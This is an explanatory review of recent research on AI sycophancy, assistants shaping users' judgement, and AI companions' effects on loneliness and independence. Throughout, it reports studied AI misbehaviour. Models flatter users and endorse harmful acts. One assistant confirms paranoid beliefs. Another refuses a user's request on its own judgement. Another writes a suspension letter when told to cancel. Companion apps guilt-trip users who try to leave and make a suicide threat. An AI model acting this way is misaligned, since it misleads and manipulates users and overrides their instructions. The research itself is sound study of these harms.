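Developers also use AI models as graders, and these graders can accidentally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for 20 pleasant-sounding values. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for one trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, even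 though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Sycophancy probably has several small causes, which would make it harder to remove.

### Eleven models and a forum for quarrels

Most early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied social sycophancy, their broader term for affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it has flattered the user while contradicting them.

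Researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher.

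A second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The third set described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

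The flattery is often hard to spot because it isn't effusive. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### What one conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other half got one that disapproved of what they had done.

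People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right", or roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In messages to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical ones.

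One possible reason is that flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Marta could have good reasons to be angry with her manager and still have missed that he was covering for a sick colleague. A friend might raise that possibility, but a chatbot that has only her account and tends to agree with it probably won't.

People rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

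Two obvious remedies did not reduce the effect of flattery on participants' judgement. One was to give the same flattery in a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one. The other was to tell participants that a reply came from an AI system and not from a person, which made them trust it less but did not change its effect on their judgement. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were affected more, which is a concern because chatbots have a reputation for neutrality.

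These experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that doesn't. They have no group that thought the conflict over alone, so the 25% only compares the effects of two kinds of advice and doesn't show how far either moved people from where they started. The researchers also tried neutral replies, but people tended to read those as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people in the flattering group may have been right all along, and some in the other group may have apologised for nothing.

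### Whom should a chatbot be compared with?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a comment in the journal that published the study, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepted the experimental findings but questioned the comparison with humans. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), which quotes both sides of the exchange, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too, and that a less agreeable assistant might also seem less empathetic.

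Cheng and colleagues conceded part of this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, writing that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many people expect that neutrality from AI. A second comparison, with paid online workers, gave similar results. The researchers left open whether close friends would have been more or less agreeable than the strangers.

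The reply seems fair, but Meng's point limits what we can conclude from the 49%. Redditors are unusually willing to tell people off. If Marta would otherwise have asked her sister, the chatbot may be no more flattering than the person it replaces. But her sister will still be around next year, when the advice turns out well or badly.

### Are newer models any better?

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still favour the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. Each message described a decision and said which way the writer was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the writer's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

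Averages like these don't show the large differences between models. In a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which counts agreement only where the user's claim called for some challenge, rates for 14 models ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

How models rank for sycophancy also depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that put the same models in opposite order. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on the benchmark that mainly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on the one that measures social sycophancy.

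Some tests may also count good manners as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote people's replies to forum posts to sound more receptive while keeping their conclusions the same, and the replies then scored higher for social sycophancy. A reply such as "I can see why that meeting upset you, but you owe him an apology" might therefore count against a model, even though a tactful friend would say the same thing. This objection is weaker against Cheng's main measure, which is whether the reply endorses what the person did.

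### What memory adds

Marta's chatbot has a saved note that she finds her manager difficult. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect chatbots' answers, using invented users and 3,298 questions written to invite agreement. They added different material before each question and compared the models' answers with their answers to the question alone.

| What the model received before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
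|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths and science | −1.45 |

The profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. So memory tends to make assistants more agreeable, but some developers have evidently found ways to keep the effect close to zero. The effect also shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

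How users phrased their questions mattered more than the profile did. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user sounded closed to disagreement, and in 14% when the user sounded open to it.

These users were synthetic, with tidy profiles that real memory systems may not produce. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found the same general pattern. The largest increases in agreement came with memory profiles, for example 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models echoed a user's outlook more only when they could infer it from the conversations.

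### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

Two mathematical arguments suggest that flattery can work even on people who don't want to hear it. Both concern an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly by the rules of probability.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start with a person who has a guess, *h\**, about how something works, tells a chatbot, and gets an example back. An honest chatbot would draw the example, *d*, from the world. A flattering one draws it from the cases that would be typical if her guess were true, with probability p(*d* | *h\**). She doesn't know this, so she applies the usual rule to every hypothesis *h*:

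new belief in *h* ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × old belief in *h*

The examples teach her nothing about the world, because they came from her own guess. Averaged over all the guesses she might have stated and all the examples she might have got back, her belief in each hypothesis stays the same. But each person sees only one series of examples, and those keep fitting the person's guess. If 30% of a crowd started out favouring the right answer, about 30% would still favour it after many rounds, but by then nearly everyone would be certain of their own answer.

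Batista and Griffiths also tried a version of this on 557 people, who had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, although the example fits both rules. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied the examples, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random even numbers. With a chatbot instructed to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found it, so the low success rates seem to have come from the choice of examples and not from the compliments.

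The second argument is about a chatbot that says only true things. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who gives an opinion each round and gets one fact in reply. Suppose the council is acting in good faith, but Marta can't decide whether it is. Each day there are two new facts about the library plan, each with a 60% chance of suggesting good faith, and the chatbot tells her one of them.

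| How the chatbot picks the fact | Chance that it counts against the council |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% |
| To please Marta, who has just said she suspects the council | 64% |
| To please Marta, who has just said she trusts it | 16% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two facts looks bad for the council (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Marta treats each fact as if the chatbot had picked it at random. When she voices a few suspicions early on, the chatbot gives her more facts that look bad for the council, which make her more likely to voice suspicion the next day. Nobody lies to her, but once she has heard twelve more facts against the council than for it, she has gone from even odds to 99% sure of something false.

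In the simulations, users became 99% sure of a falsehood less often when the chatbot was restricted to facts, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped. A warned user has to work out how often it does, and if it flatters her constantly, she notices that its answers follow her opinions and stops listening. The risk was higher when only some of the replies were flattering, because the others still made the chatbot worth listening to. Selected facts misled warned users more than made-up claims did, presumably because the selection is harder to detect.

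Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain cases like Eugene Torres's. Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was living in a false universe after weeks of talking with a chatbot. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he carried on.

The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking. It can't show how common spirals are, and for warned users the extra risk was sometimes small. The model also gives the user no source of information besides the chatbot. Marta could read the council's minutes or ask someone who has been to the meetings. A few facts that the chatbot didn't choose might be enough to stop the spiral early.

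### Flattering advice that still helped

Conlon and Schwardmann supply the main evidence on the other side. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much to invest, and what somebody's tax bill would be. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

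The chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, though they should have ended up further apart if they had taken those considerations at face value. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices differed by about one standard deviation, and the chatbot reduced that gap by about a fifth. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

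Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that even a flattering adviser passes on information. If 38% of what it says counts against someone's plan, that may include points they hadn't thought of. People used to chatbots may also discount the praise. Those who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others did. The choices also converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and more facts.

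A second chatbot, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77% of the time. It didn't bring people closer together as the first chatbot had, though it also didn't push them further apart than deciding alone would have.

This seems to conflict with Cheng's results, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproving advice. The topics also differed. A chatbot can have more information about tax than the person asking, so its advice can help even when it flatters. Its only information about a quarrel is one party's account. Marta's question about quitting involves both kinds of topic. The chatbot can probably help her by working out how long six months' savings will last, but it can add little except agreement on whether her manager is a bully.

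Cheng's participants preferred a chatbot that sided with them to one that criticised them, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings can both be true, because people may want some flattery, roughly the amount they already get.

Most of those decisions involved small sums and said little about the person making them. Nobody's self-image depends on estimating a stranger's tax bill.

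### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, list Anthropic as their affiliation.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that, in a given situation, her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her to rank economic needs above nature when that isn't her own view. Even if she knows what she thinks, she could ask the assistant to draft a public comment because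 she is short of time, and submit something that misstates her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation had features that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What could become distorted | How it typically arose | Conversations with signs that it happened |
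|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirmed what the user already suspected | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The assistant ruled on who was right, or called a partner "toxic" | None found |
| Actions | The assistant wrote complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume for illustration, about 76,000 would show it.

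About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so the overall average is a poor estimate for someone who mainly uses an assistant to talk about her life.

The problem was usually a loop like the one in Chandra's simulations, in which users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. It was seldom invented facts. In the severe cases, some users came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were coordinating against them, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

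Users often liked these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and came back saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who had taken on false beliefs still rated the conversations above average, and most expressed no regret. Approval is therefore a poor guide for training, because users who don't notice they have been misled will give a thumbs-up just as users who have been helped do.

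To find out whether a developer's training rewards such replies, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which steers training by predicting which reply people would prefer. On prompts designed to make the model favour disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that this part of the training wasn't correcting the problem.

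The 8% doesn't measure how many people Claude harmed, because a conversation could be rated "moderate" when the user kept asking what to do about something important, as people do with a good lawyer. The raters were AI models, and although over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study covers one product and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the assistant caused anything. People in a crisis may seek out a chatbot, and they might have made the same mistakes with a friend's encouragement. On the other hand, the researchers saw only single conversations, so the counts of actual harm would leave out anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again.

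Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users leave ratings.

### Letting the assistant write it

An assistant that helps people write can also influence what they say. Suppose Marta writes to her councillor using software that finishes her sentences, and its suggestions favour closing the library. She might accept a few because they read well. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues tested writing assistants that favoured one side of a question. According to Sharma and colleagues, the assistants shifted the opinions in the texts people wrote. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, adds that people's attitudes afterwards shifted too.

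The second effect is more troubling for autonomy. Marta could reread the letter to catch anything she doesn't believe, but rereading won't help if writing it has changed her beliefs, because she will then agree with what it says.

Yang studied what happens when people delegate an action they have already decided on. An assistant with a long record of a user's past conversations sometimes gives that record more weight than the latest instruction, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. One user asked for a final image prompt, and the assistant refused because he had already announced several "final" attempts that day and seemed to be procrastinating.

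In an experiment with 360 people, users told an AI assistant to cancel something, and in one version the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. Three-quarters of the people who got that letter sent it. Eleven of those who sent it said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, though others may have decided that suspending was wiser. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people finished the task, but the decision stayed with them, and the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

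In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues found users who asked whether to shower or eat first, and who said they couldn't make decisions alone. The transcripts don't show whether relying on the assistant had weakened these people's judgement or whether they relied on it because they were already struggling. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research in which AI improved short-run productivity while reducing longer-run gains, but being productive and judging well are different abilities. To test for lost judgement, researchers would have to give some people an assistant for months, take it away, and compare their decisions with those of people who never had one.

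### When is it reasonable to rely on an assistant?

Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deskilling and deference. Deskilling is losing an ability. Sailors who use GPS forget how to steer by the stars, but they aren't disempowered, because they still know where they are and still go where they want. Deference is letting someone else decide, as patients often do with doctors. It becomes disempowering if it leaves the patient with false beliefs or a treatment that doesn't fit her values.

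By this standard, Marta can let a chatbot calculate how long her savings will last, even if her arithmetic gets worse. The result doesn't depend on what she hopes to hear, and she can check it against her bank balance. She can also let it tidy up her resignation letter, provided she reads it before sending it. Asking it whether she has treated her manager fairly is riskier, because the answer tends to depend on what she hopes to hear, she can't easily check it, and she'll need to be able to judge other people's behaviour in her next job.

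Oddly, the definition of situational disempowerment counts anyone with a false belief as partly disempowered, even someone who trusted a wrong weather forecast. It also covers only how things turn out in a given situation, not what the person could do for herself. If Marta asked an excellent assistant about every quarrel for ten years, and it always told her the truth and respected her values, she would never be situationally disempowered. But by the end she might have lost the ability to tell a good assistant from a flattering one, so she might not notice if the company changed the model.

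## Do AI companions make people less independent?

Researchers don't yet know whether AI companions make people less independent. Most studies measure how lonely or happy users are, and very few measure how well they judge things for themselves. In trials lasting a few weeks, companions had little average effect on people's social lives. Year-long studies link heavier use to less contact with other people and slightly lower well-being, but they can't show which causes which. The clearest threat to autonomy so far is that some apps make users feel guilty for logging off.

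### What a companion adds to a chatbot

Suppose Marta installs a companion app and creates a character called Theo. The language model that writes Theo's messages may be much like the one she asks about her job, but the app gives it a name, a personality and perhaps a face and a voice. The app stores her sister's name and details of her last argument with her manager, and it sends messages saying that Theo missed her. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can also message her first, for example at lunchtime to ask how her meeting went.

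Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) divide this "relationship-seeking" behaviour into humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and relationship-building actions, such as gradually confiding more in the user. They could turn the behaviour up or down with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal workings that strengthens or weakens a chosen trait. A company can therefore choose how affectionate Theo is. One app, Nika AI, writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges (Chen and Hiniker, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, 2026).

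People can also make a companion out of a generic chatbot. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, reports the view of a Stanford workshop that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment in which 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companions. Some of the relationship evidently comes from the user.

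### Practice or replacement

The hopeful hypothesis is that a companion gives people the confidence to deal with others. It draws on attachment theory, which originally described infants and their carers. In this theory, a good attachment figure is both a "safe haven" that comforts people in distress and a "secure base" from which they can explore and act for themselves. Marta, for example, might rehearse a difficult conversation with Theo before having it with her manager. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions can play both roles, though he says the evidence that they work as a secure base is the most tentative.

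The opposite hypothesis is that companions take the place of people who would disagree with Marta. Her sister has her own opinions, gets tired and sometimes tells Marta she is being unfair. Theo is always available and, like most chatbots, tends to agree. Nanyang Technological University (2026) describes a gradual version of this worry, in which people used to an agreeable partner start to find conversations with other people more demanding and put less into them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, add that other humans would then have a smaller share of the influence on a person. For Marta, that would mean losing some of her outside perspective.

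Both could be true of the same person at different times. Theo might help Marta through a lonely month, and then she might see her sister less because evenings with him are easy.

### Trials lasting days or weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the trial that tests these hypotheses most directly. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how the activity affected their relationships with family and friends. Over the first two weeks, people who chatted with the companion reported a growing desire to connect with others, which fits the practice hypothesis better than the replacement one.

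The trial was small, though, and with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The average also doesn't show how people differed, and those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more effects on how they dealt with other people. But these were self-reports, and people who take a companion seriously may report changes because they expect them.

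*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, four-week trial. It assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of using one compared with not using one. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that the trial also used ChatGPT, which isn't tuned for emotional support, and excluded anyone under 18.

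Other trials have found clear benefits. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Over a week of daily use, each session relieved loneliness, but the effect didn't build up. De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt closer to their university than students who got no app.

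In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, however, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that texting a chatbot for two weeks didn't bring the same psychological benefits as texting a human stranger, which reduced loneliness more. Each day, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had briefly met face to face first, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both objections are fair, but a fellow student can also introduce someone to their own friends, which Sam couldn't do even with a better memory.

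These results conflict less than they seem to, because each trial compared companions with something different. Companions did well against YouTube or nothing, no better or worse than word games, and badly against another student. By Knox and colleagues' definition, a companion harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Theo may therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone, but probably not for someone who would otherwise have phoned her sister.

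In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10). The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16).

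Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the AI, which brought them into contact with others. This is good evidence that AI can replace people without anyone intending it to, even when it is used for something that doesn't seem social. The evidence about loneliness itself is weaker, because participants knew they had given up ChatGPT and may have expected to feel better, and because the result could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.03).

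### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

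Both measures are reasonable, but only the results from the single question support a vicious circle. The results may differ because the single question picks up moods that change from month to month, while the broader measure reflects friendships, which take longer to fade.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to use it intensively a year later, and also to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through continued heavy use, and that link was very weak.

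The researchers also tested whether companions lower well-being by replacing time with people. The figures below are in standard deviations. For example, −0.17 means that people whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average tended to be 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people, after accounting for the other factors measured.

| Kind of use at follow-up | Link with in-person time | Link with well-being that runs through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
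|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Use for companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding in the chatbot | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with people mainly explains the lower well-being, because the links that don't run through in-person time weren't statistically significant. Their estimates don't really support this. Those links are two to three times as large as the ones that do run through in-person time, and may have missed significance only because the sample was small. The links through in-person time are also tiny, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

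The link between heavier use and less time with people is stronger, but the study measured both in the same survey. Marta might see fewer friends because she spends her evenings with Theo, or spend her evenings with Theo because her friends have moved away. Also, almost two-thirds of the participants didn't complete the second survey. If those who dropped out were the ones who had lost interest in the app, or the ones it had hurt most, the results could be wrong in either direction.

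### What users say

Interviews can't establish effects, but they can show what people use companions for. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 users of the companion app Replika named gaps in their relationships that it could fill. One, a 40-year-old woman whose chronic disability often kept her at home, said Replika gave her stability and reassurance that she had trouble finding in people. Most described their companions as additions to human relationships. One ChatGPT user had confided something to the chatbot and then deleted it from its memory. A friend would have remembered it and might have brought it up again, which could have annoyed or helped her.

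People can become strongly attached to AI companions. In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts showed more grief than ChatGPT users' posts did after a major update. Replika's users had not chosen the change. People who rely on a friend are also exposed to that friend's decisions, but those who rely on an AI companion depend on a company that has never met them.

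Strong attachment still seems to be uncommon. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate. Among 1,060 American teenagers in a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation, while 18% had used one to practise social interactions. The survey supports both hypotheses but doesn't show what happened to either group afterwards.

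### Apps that make it hard to leave

A companion app usually earns more when its users stay longer, so the company has a reason to interfere when they try to leave. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Some messages appealed to guilt, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Others implied that the user needed permission to leave, such as one in which the character grabs the user's wrist. In an experiment on a sample of the general public, such messages significantly increased engagement.

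De Freitas thinks these tactics work because people in close relationships have separate impulses to seek comfort and to give it. If Marta logs off while Theo seems upset, she gives up someone who comforts her and abandons someone who appears to need her. He predicts that the tactics will work better on more attached users, and that people who feel responsible for a companion will cut back more on human relationships. Researchers have not yet tested either prediction. If he is right, a companion could draw Marta away from other people by using up her willingness to look after someone.

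Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions kept coaxing users to continue, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some made unwanted sexual advances. One produced a suicide threat when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited on social media and contacted some people because they had posted about their experiences, so the interviews show that this behaviour happens but not how often.

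Even without these tactics, a relationship with a companion has no natural ending. Friends move away and romances end, but Theo will be there for as long as the company runs the service. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. They contrast such companions with some of the Tamagotchi virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left.

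Marta has decided to go to bed, and the message gives her no good reason to change her mind, because the app would send it whether or not staying up was good for her. On Klenk's account, that indifference makes the message manipulative, even if she can see exactly what the app is doing. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions can become harmful when designers serve users' first-order desires at the expense of their second-order ones.

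### Loneliness and independent judgement

Loneliness and independence can vary separately. If Marta leaves her job and moves to a town where she knows nobody, she may be lonely for a year while making every decision herself. Someone else may be very content with an AI companion but unable to choose a flat or end an argument without asking it. In a study that measured only loneliness, the second person would appear to be doing better.

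Relying on an AI companion isn't in itself a loss of independence, any more than relying on a sister is. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, for instance because they leave important judgements to the chatbot. They looked for signs of it in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after setting aside pure role-play.

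At least one sign appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about twelve. The signs included repeated requests for support and expectations of care, which may be harmless, as well as dependency and reduced confidence in one's own judgement, which are closer to a loss of independence. The study comes closest to direct evidence on the question, but it can't show that companions caused any of this, because it had no comparison group and many of the chat histories were too short to show anyone changing.

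To measure independence, researchers would have to look at what people do when their companion encourages something they don't want. One simple test would be to ask users each Sunday how much time they want to spend with their companion that week, then compare their answers with the app's records. If the time they spent increasingly exceeded the time they intended over several months, that would suggest they were losing control of their use. Randomly turning off the guilt-inducing messages that companions send when users say goodbye, for half the users, would show how much of the excess those messages cause.

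Judgement is harder to test. Researchers could randomly give some people a companion for six months, others an ordinary chatbot and others neither, and record how each person makes real decisions. Useful measures would include how often people discuss a decision with someone who might object, whether they can explain a choice without citing the companion, and whether they ever go against its advice. The trial would have to follow people after the companion was gone, since Marta's confidence in talking to her manager might depend on talking to Theo first.

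### Who benefits and who is at risk

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes two theories that make opposite predictions about who gains from AI companions. According to the compensation theory, people whose social needs are unmet are more open to AI companionship. The "rich get richer" theory is that people with plenty of friends get the most from any new way of communicating, because they are freer to experiment.

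The best-known study of this is *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, about 240 of whom also donated their chats. According to Stanford University (2026), intense use went with lower well-being among people with smaller social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. Some intense users did well, including those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful.

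People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their companions also tended to report lower well-being, even though confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that a chatbot can't confide anything in return. It may also be that people with more distressing secrets have more to tell and fewer people to tell it to. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, and the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues found only a very weak link between early confiding and later well-being.

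A second paper in the same journal, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, warns about what this pattern could do to society. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that the benefits and risks of companions fall on different people, so asking whether companions are good or bad is the wrong question. Someone with friends can use a companion to practise before seeing them, while someone without friends may use the same app as a substitute. The people who most need human support would then be the most exposed to harm.

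The argument is plausible, and it fits *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which found in interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI that similar systems intensified whatever emotional state a user already had. But it needs evidence that isolated people end up worse off with a companion than they would have been without one, and the studies so far mostly show that they are worse off than people with friends. There is also some evidence against it from a New York pilot mentioned by Fortune (2026), in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although a pilot of that kind can't rule out that they would have improved anyway. Without Replika, the housebound woman who uses it may have nobody to talk to.

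De Freitas suggests that two age groups may also be especially vulnerable: adolescents, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control, and older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after. Teenagers are still learning how to disagree with a friend and stay friends. In the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from his offline life before he died by suicide. Neither a single case nor trials that exclude under-18s can show how common such harm is among teenagers.

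## Can people tell that their own judgement has been shaped?

People mostly can't tell by introspection alone. In recent experiments, most users of a biased AI writing assistant didn't notice the bias or its effect on their opinions. In older experiments, people readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. People have a better chance of noticing if they can compare their views with something a personalised system didn't choose for them.

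### The endorsement problem

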